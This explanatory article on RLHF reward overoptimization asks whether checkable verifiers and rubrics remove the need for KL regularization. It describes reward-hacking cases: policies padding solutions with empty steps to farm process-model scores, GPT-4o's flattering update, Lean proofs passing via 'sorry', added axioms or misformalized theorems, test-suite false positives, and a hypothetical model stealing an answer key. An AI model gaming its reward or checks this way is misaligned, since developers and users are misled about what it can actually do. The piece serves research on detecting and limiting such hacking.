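# Do Verifiable and Rubric-Based Rewards End the Tradeoff Between Better Reward Models and Stronger Regularization?

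## What is the tradeoff between better reward models and stronger regularization?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and use "reference policy" for the copy of it from just before reinforcement learning.

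For most of what people ask chat assistants to do, nobody can write the reward as a formula. Developers therefore trained a second model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and used its score as the reward. This learned reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that developers care about. A better and usually more expensive measure of that quality, such as careful human judgement, is the gold reward. The two agree fairly well on ordinary responses and less well on strange ones, and reinforcement learning tends to find the strange responses that the proxy scores too highly. The result is overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

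Developers can respond by making the reward model more accurate, which takes data, labelling and computing power, or by restraining the policy so that it stays near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. Any such restraint is a form of regularization, and it also limits how much the policy can improve. The more accurate the reward model is, the less regularization the policy needs.

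### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three phases, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good example responses. The fine-tuned model then generates pairs of responses to the same prompts, human labellers pick the better response in each pair, and developers train a reward model on those choices. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

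The second phase rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of choice. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance of being chosen. The reward model is typically the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected, so the loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected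 one.

This method has two weaknesses. The labellers see only responses from the starting model, so the reward model has no direct evidence about the kinds of text the starting model rarely writes. The labellers also disagree with one another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates of 68% and 72% between labellers in two RLHF projects.

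### The objective and its exact solution

In the third phase the policy $\pi$ could simply maximize the learned reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason for not doing so, which is that the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore subtracts a charge for drifting away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

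The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows fast when the policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports in *Regularization*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use this penalty.

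The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

To get the optimal policy, we multiply the reference policy's probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the optimal policy shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. This policy is optimal because the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two arguments are the same distribution.

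Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. They also point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or on a few tied ones, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. So the penalty both preserves variety and keeps the policy where the reward model can be trusted, and only the latter has to do with reward error.

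The solution also limits what training can do. A response that the reference policy could never write stays at probability zero, and if the reward is either 0 or 1, no response becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes in a study of image generators. That limit can be very high, about 70 billion at $\beta = 0.04$.

The 0.04 figure comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm used in many of the later experiments. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, 64 in that paper. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network of about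 the policy's size to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO replaces that network with the group average. GRPO works with any source of reward, and its original form includes a KL penalty.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the standard measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels to track the gold reward through many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for validation. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the remaining labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and used the gold model to score the outcome.

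They optimized with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the policy without changing its weights and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n also moves the output distribution away from the reference policy, by a KL of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$.

In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, flattened and, under enough optimization pressure, fell. One of the paper's sample prompts is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With $n = 10$, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With $n = 100$, it selected a description of a tornado, whose proxy score was nearly four times as high but whose gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts. At $n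 = 30{,}000$, for example, the selected answer, about a pothole, scored higher than "A sponge" on both measures.

Gao and colleagues fitted those averages as functions of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. They call their constants α and β; here they are $a$ and $b$, to keep them apart from the KL coefficient, and each method has its own values:

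$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ determines how quickly gold reward improves at first, and $b$ determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The form for reinforcement learning has infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right very near the start. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also describes methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

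Differentiating shows that the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it reaches $a^2/4b$. The paper labels its plot of peak scores with $a/2b$, which is the position of the peak, not its height. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, with height $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward after its peak mostly to the policy leaving the range of text on which the proxy was trained. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. If the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved random noise, selecting on it would waste some effort on the noise, but gold reward would still rise whenever the proxy did.

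### Two levers

A developer can change two things. The first is the reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If $a$ stays fixed and $b$ falls enough to raise $a/b$ from 2 to 3, the peak comes at 2.7 times the $d$, or 7.4 times the KL, and is about 1.8 times as high. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

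This lever is expensive, and the price rises. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory makes the attainable gain in gold reward grow roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, the most that the policy may drift. Whichever of the two is smaller holds back the gain. With too small a $K$ the developer leaves improvement on the table, and with too large a $K$ the policy starts to exploit the proxy, so the budget should grow in step with $\log M$. And logarithms grow slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase in labelling, and it raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. The fit to the measured peaks was close,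 although for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted practically as well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an exact reweighting of sampled responses and did not train policies, so their law has yet to meet the messier behaviour of real reinforcement learning.

Developers can also update the reward model during training with new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round and the distances can be added together. Each round requires new labelling.

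The second lever is to stop before the peak. A developer can raise $\beta$, end the run early, or use a smaller $n$. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty affected gold reward in the same way as early stopping. When they varied $\beta$, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, and a higher penalty made the run settle after less drift. A higher penalty also raised the proxy reward for a given amount of drift but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

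They caution that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters and that PPO already limits how fast the policy changes at each step. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, contradicts their measurement, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. In the one direct test described here, though, the penalty slowed the policy's change without altering its direction.

On the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, a policy that stops halfway to the peak keeps about 85% of the best attainable gain, whereas one that goes twice as far as the peak keeps about 61%. For best-of-n, the figures are 75% and zero. Stopping short loses less than overshooting, and developers rarely have a gold reward to show where the peak lies, so it makes sense to leave a margin by stopping early, even though this gives up some reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds the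 same tradeoff in theory for a softened version of best-of-n. When the proxy contains error, stronger selection offers more reward but also magnifies the error, so an intermediate strength works best.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the two drawbacks similarly: new data for the reward is expensive to collect, while the KL penalty slows training and limits how much the policy can learn. It proposes a different form of regularization that steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response makes the score drop.

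A KL penalty can also fail completely when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward despite the penalty, while being no more useful than the reference policy. When the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy steadily more useful. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed error, but other sources of reward could still have heavy-tailed error.

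### Overfitting and reward hacking

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. A model that overfits has memorized its training examples and does worse on fresh examples by the same measure. An overoptimized policy may score just as well on fresh prompts when the proxy is used to score them. For this reason, Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, calls overoptimization a problem of measurement rather than generalization. Detecting it requires a different and better measure, because testing on held-out prompts with the same proxy will not reveal it. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two less sharply, treating overfitting as the special case of overoptimization in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Overfitting can also contribute to overoptimization, because a reward model that overfits its comparisons has more errors for the policy to exploit.

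Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Overoptimization occurs when average proxy reward keeps rising while average gold reward stalls or falls. A policy may hack the reward on one task in twenty and improve on the rest, so that average gold reward still rises. Gold reward can also stall because the proxy is noisy, even if no response contains an identifiable trick.

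The two often occur together. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and this signal overpowered the others in training. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in trial comparisons. Expert testers thought it felt off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

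### Verifiers and rubrics

For some tasks, the reward can come from a program that checks whether a response passes, called a verifier, instead of a learned reward model. If a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and tells the model to put its answer in a box, the verifier returns 1 if the box contains 408 and 0 otherwise. A test suite does the same for code, and a proof checker does it for formal mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and described it as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model.

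Most advice, explanation and writing has no single answer to match. For such tasks developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria for a good response to one particular prompt. A judge, which is another language model, decides which of the criteria a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn its verdicts into a reward with a weighted sum,

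$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. They weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. Pitfalls get 0.9, with wording that makes avoiding the mistake count as success.

A prompt might come from someone with a painful, swollen calf after a long flight. The rubric might ask that the response urge prompt medical care for a possible blood clot (1.0), ask about breathlessness (0.7), use plain language (0.3) and avoid recommending massage (0.9). A response that does everything except ask about breathlessness earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Other designs give faults a negative weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight, and the total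 still lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one grade from 1 to 10, which did better overall than the weighted sum.

There is no firm line between verifiers and rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, checked against a known answer, is a verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mixes the two in one list, using a program to check the criteria it can and leaving the rest to language judgement. Ackermann and colleagues class learned reward models, rule-based checks and judges all as proxy rewards. The objective and its solution apply unchanged to each of them, because $r$ can be any function of the prompt and the response. They differ in how much error $r$ contains, which leads some researchers to think that verifiable rewards have made overoptimization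 a much smaller problem.

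## Who says that checkable rewards remove the problem, and why?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes the claim most boldly. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) calls RLVR the major new stage of training that year. He writes that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are short stages that use little computing power. RLVR trains against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", so developers can optimize for much longer. By his account, the laboratories used computing power meant for pretraining on these runs instead, and most of the year's progress came from longer reinforcement learning on models of about the same size.

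Karpathy had made the converse argument sixteen months earlier. In a passage of *RLHF is just barely RL* that Willison (2024) quotes, he called the learned reward model "just a vibe check", a measure of what looks good to raters, and said that RLHF cannot run for long before the policy learns to exploit the reward model. He contrasted this with the board game Go, where the reward takes little compute to evaluate and is "impossible to game". He doubted that anyone could easily write such a reward for summarizing an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. By April 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he attributed the rapid progress of coding models partly to unit tests, which either pass or fail. He still gave writing as his example of work that is hard to judge.

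Others claim only that checkable rewards reduce the problem. On the closing slide of *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert writes that verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models" and that the KL penalty therefore plays a smaller role. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, writes that deterministic verifiers are harder to exploit than neural reward models and make stable training possible at scale. Neither says that a verifier cannot be gamed. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert tells students that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it" and gives models that exploit graders and test harnesses as a current example.

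### The argument at full strength

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed most of the fall in gold reward to the policy producing text unlike the text the proxy was trained on. A program that looks for 408 in a box is not trained, so it has no training distribution for the policy to leave. It returns the same result whether the surrounding text is terse, rambling or half in another language. If its errors do not grow as the policy drifts, the main reason for keeping the policy close to its starting point disappears.

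A verifier also has different costs from labelling. Each new round of labels costs money and improves the reward less than the last, whereas a verifier has an upfront cost and can then grade millions of responses for little more than the cost of running it.

The argument also doesn't need a perfect verifier. On the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted for reinforcement learning, smaller errors that raise $a/b$ from 2 to 10 would move the peak in gold reward from a distance $d$ of 2.7 to about 8,100, farther than any realistic run would go. A verifier with small errors could therefore be as good as a perfect one in practice. This extrapolation assumes that a verifier's errors do harm gradually, as a learned model's did in those experiments. A single hole in a test suite might do harm abruptly, because once a policy finds the hole, it can exploit it on every task of the same kind.

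Karpathy's word "non-gameable" fits Go better than code, because the rules of Go define winning, whereas a test suite checks only a sample of what a program does. He also says in his review that he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025, because they are nearly always verifiable and laboratories can train on tasks close to them. "Training on the test set is a new art form", he wrote. Even if every answer in such training is correct, the score can stop reflecting the general ability that people took it to measure.

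### How DeepSeek-R1 divided its rewards

Karpathy points to DeepSeek-R1 for examples of what RLVR can produce. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) first described the model in January 2025, and the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September.

The project produced two models. The team trained one of them, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning with GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning inside the required tags. An answer matcher graded mathematics, and test cases graded code. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million graded responses in total. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics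 Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The team hardly restrained the policy. It set the KL coefficient to 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to recent drift. At that coefficient, the $e^{1/\beta}$ limit on how much likelier a response can become is $e^{1000}$, which is too large to have any practical effect.

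Guo and colleagues give two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether to score final answers or single steps. They had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models to keep up would have taken substantial computing power and complicated the pipeline. They judged that improving the reward model was too demanding, and chose a checkable reward that they thought would let them do without stronger regularization.

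Building good verifiers still took work, and the verifiers had gaps. The team excluded mathematical proofs from its 26,000 mathematics questions because it could not easily check whether a proof was correct. When it gathered several thousand programming-contest problems for a supervised stage, the official tests were not public, so it had a language model write programs to generate tests. It kept only the tests that correct submissions passed and that caught incorrect ones. Another 22,000 questions, on science, were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earns the accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

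Rewarding correct answers did not make R1-Zero's reasoning easy to read. The model sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it also performed poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the second model, R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because people prefer readable text.

For general requests, Guo and colleagues went back to learned reward models when training R1. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner and matched the two sides for length. They trained a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and they used the preference rewards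 only in the last 400 because they had found that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. They plot one example, a run of about 700 steps in which the helpfulness reward rose while the model's solve rate on Codeforces programming problems fell.

The plot is better evidence of damage to a related ability than of overoptimization in the strict sense, because the helpfulness model was not meant to measure programming skill. The benefit of the preference rewards is also hard to judge. Over the final stage, R1's score rose by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares responses, while its mathematics scores rose by about two points. But DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so Arena-Hard is closer to the proxy reward than an independent measure would be, even though it uses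 a different judge.

So the tradeoff remained for part of R1's training. The team trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with almost no penalty, using tasks whose answers a rule could grade. When only a learned model could grade the answers, they stopped after 400 steps, which is early stopping. Guo and colleagues write that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

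### Putting a learned reward back

DeepSeek based its case against neural reward models on its experience in training. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already made a direct comparison on a smaller scale in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on mathematics questions with known answers. One run used only a success reward for a correct final answer, and others added a learned reward model's score.

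The team tried two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model estimates how likely a solution is to be correct, and a process reward model scores every step of the reasoning. To label the steps without human graders, the team had a 7-billion-parameter model continue eight times from each step and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next token.

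| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Success reward alone | 30.58% |
| Success reward plus outcome model | 30.57% |
| Success reward plus process model, after one of five passes | 11.16% |
| Success reward plus process model with both repairs | 31.44% |

The outcome model made no difference. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because it estimates what the success reward already measures exactly. The process model cut accuracy to less than half the starting model's. The policy had learned to pad its solutions with short, empty steps. One response, to a question asking for the tenth term of a sequence, earned a total reward of 146.42. It contained headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the process model scored above 0.9, and later steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji.

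The exploit worked because a correct answer was worth 5 points and each step added its own score of up to 1. Six padding steps at 0.9 therefore scored more than a correct answer. Even the worthless steps near the end, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20, added up to more than that once there were a few dozen. The run's KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, even though its coefficient of 0.1 was a hundred times R1-Zero's.

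Two repairs put a ceiling on the sum. The first, called Clip, replaces each step's score $r_k$ with $\min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something. The other, Delta, subtracts from each step's score the score of the step after it. In a solution with $K$ steps, the last step gets no process reward and the one before it keeps its full score, so the terms cancel:

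$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-2}\big(r_k - r_{k+1}\big) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

The process reward then adds up to the score of the first step, which is at most 1, no matter how many steps the policy writes. With both repairs, the process model did better than the success reward alone. The gain was less than a point here, but Gao, Xu and colleagues also found improvements across other models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with one exception on one measure.

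This experiment supports the claim less than the collapse alone would suggest. The comparison shows that a learned estimate of correctness is redundant when the answer can be checked exactly, and that a learned score can ruin a run that would have been safe with the check alone. But much of the damage came from adding up scores without a limit, and a program that awarded a point per step would have encouraged the same padding. The experiment also didn't look for exploits of the success reward itself, such as correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

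### A sound proof checker

Beren (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, addresses that last gap. A verifier replaces a very complex set of wishes with a crude test of whether the answer is right, and it gives the same reward whether the model derived the answer honestly or stole the answer key from another company's computers. A developer could add a learned reward model, or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, to catch the theft. Beren expects this to catch a lot of obvious hacking. But the policy then optimizes against the combination, and whether this works depends again on how well a learned model generalizes.

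The objection applies most to checks that look only at a final answer. Formal proof checking is the best case for the claim because it covers every step. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write the theorem and its proof in a formal language that a program can read. A small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the kernel is sound and the axioms are consistent, no proof of a false theorem passes, however long, strange or confidently written it is. The false positive rate therefore stays at zero however far the policy drifts, which leaves no errors for a better reward model or stronger regularization to correct.

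The software around the kernel needs some care. Lean lets authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and issues a warning instead of an error, so a training script that checks only for errors would reward an empty proof. A policy could also try to declare the theorem as a new axiom or exploit a bug in the kernel. Developers can close the first two loopholes with a short list of rules and reduce the risk from bugs by running a second, independent checker.

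The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. They intend to write that for every number $n$ there is a $p$ that is larger than $n$ and prime, but mistakenly write that for every $n$ there is a $p$ such that, if $p$ is larger than $n$, then $p$ is prime. This is trivially true, because choosing $p = n$ makes the "if" condition false. The kernel correctly accepts the one-line proof. Formal verification of software has the same weakness. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

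How much mistakes in formal statements matter depends on who writes the statements. If people write them before training, the policy can find the limited number of mistakes already there but can't add new ones, and people can look for them by inspecting theorems with suspiciously short proofs. If the policy must translate an informal problem into a formal statement and then prove it, training optimizes the translation as well as the proof, and the easiest way to earn the reward is to write a statement that is easy to prove. A person or another system must then judge whether the translation is faithful, which reintroduces the kind of error that the kernel had removed.

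Beren's thief example still applies, in a milder form. A proof copied from a stolen file is still valid, so the checker would correctly accept it, and training would reinforce the theft along with the proof.

### Three claims in one

The statements by Karpathy, Lambert and Wolfe run together several propositions that could be true or false separately.

One claim is that reward quality is no longer a bottleneck. This is true by construction when a sound proof checker is applied to a faithfully formalized theorem. For answer matchers and test suites, it has to be tested empirically, and it would fail if verifier reward kept rising during training while a stricter measure of the same skill stalled or fell. It would also fail, though less dramatically, if good verifiers were scarce. In its report on Karpathy's views, The Decoder describes the main challenge as building a large, varied and high-quality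 set of training environments. Developers therefore still have to work to get good rewards, but the work is now engineering instead of labeling.

A separate claim is that the optimizer no longer needs regularization. Accurate rewards don't establish this, because the KL penalty also preserves variety in the policy's responses. Lambert makes a weaker claim. He says that the penalty matters less, but that regularization is returning in another form, to limit drift between the policy that generates the responses and the policy being updated. DeepSeek still used a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. Testing whether regularization is still needed would require comparing runs that differ only in regularization and measuring more than the reward.

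The most ambitious claim extends the argument to rubrics. Karpathy does not make this claim, and the reasoning about verifiers does not automatically apply, because a rubric's judge is a language model and, like any other, is familiar with only a limited range of text. *Chasing the Tail*, a 2026 conference paper, argues separately that overoptimization comes from errors at the top of the reward scale, where a reward model cannot distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. The starting model rarely writes excellent responses, so examples must come from elsewhere, such as a stronger model. A reward model trained on those examples may learn to reward the stronger model's mannerisms instead of the quality of its responses. Rubrics can be written from the same examples without rewarding the mannerisms. The paper reports that rubrics built this way substantially mitigate overoptimization,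 which is a weaker claim than "non-gameable". Whether it holds depends on how the judge behaves after a policy has trained against it for a long time.

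## What should happen, in theory, when a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers?

Unlike a sound proof checker, a test suite can accept a wrong answer. The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. When the reward is 0 or 1, this solution makes false positives more common, but it makes correct answers more common by the same factor.

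### Pass or fail

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the verifier accepts every correct answer and a few wrong ones. Let $p$ be the reference policy's rate of correct answers and $q$ its rate of false positives. The solution multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and that of every rejected answer by 1. After rescaling,

$$\text{true success} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p-q+(p+q)\,e^{1/\beta}}, \qquad \text{false positives} = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p-q+(p+q)\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

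The ratio of true success to false positives is $p/q$ for every $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the rejected answers disappear and true success approaches $p/(p+q)$.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives formulas for the pass rate and the KL, and shows that accepted answers keep their relative probabilities. It treats every answer the verifier accepts as valid. The split into correct answers and false positives is derived here from those formulas, as are the numbers below, for a prompt with $p = 20\%$ and $q = 2\%$.

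| $\beta$ | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0 |
| 1 | 39.5% | 3.9% | 56.6% | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 88.8% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 1.37 |
| Limit as $\beta \to 0$ | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 1.51 |

The KL never exceeds $\ln(1/(p+q))$, which here is $\ln(1/0.22)$, or about 1.5 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). Best-of-11 sampling moves a policy's output roughly as far.

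In this table, weakening the penalty always raises true success a little, whereas optimizing too far against the learned reward models that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reduced gold reward. But below $\beta = 0.1$ there is almost nothing left to gain, and only a better verifier or a better reference policy can raise the ceiling. Halving $q$ raises it from 90.9% to 95.2%.

The same $\beta$ also restrains the policy more on some prompts than on others. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

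### A hard prompt

Suppose the reference policy is right on a prompt only 0.1% of the time, with false positives still at 2%. The ceiling on accuracy is $0.1/2.1$, or 4.8%, and about 95% of rewarded answers are wrong. Training with a small $\beta$ raises the pass rate from 2.1% to nearly 100%, so a developer watching the reward would think the policy had learned to solve the problem.

True success has still risen 48-fold, so training helped if we count only correct answers. But the wrong answers the model gives after training pass the verifier, which rejected almost all of the wrong answers it gave before.

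A KL penalty cannot remove an exploit that the reference policy already produces. Raising $\beta$ makes the exploit rarer, but makes correct answers rarer by the same factor. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty also penalizes a policy for writing what the reference policy would rarely write, but not for abandoning most of what it used to write. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already used them.

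For the prompt with $p = 20\%$, a policy that always used the exploit would have a KL of $\ln(1/0.02)$, or 3.9 nats. At $\beta = 0.04$, its penalty would be 0.16, against 0.06 for the ideal mix of accepted answers, and both would earn a reward of 1. The ideal mix therefore scores higher on the objective, but at R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001 it does so by only about 0.002.

### Resampling has the same ceiling

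A developer can reach $p/(p+q)$ without any training by sampling answers until one passes and returning that one. Allowing more samples does not raise the chance that the returned answer is correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It used each problem's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs worked.

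Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, even with unlimited resampling.

Stroebl and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that divides tasks into easy and hard. In their measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests catch three quarters of wrong programs. These values put the accuracy ceiling at 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Over all tasks, resampling until a program passes the tests raises accuracy from 56% to 72%, while the apparent success rate approaches 100%.

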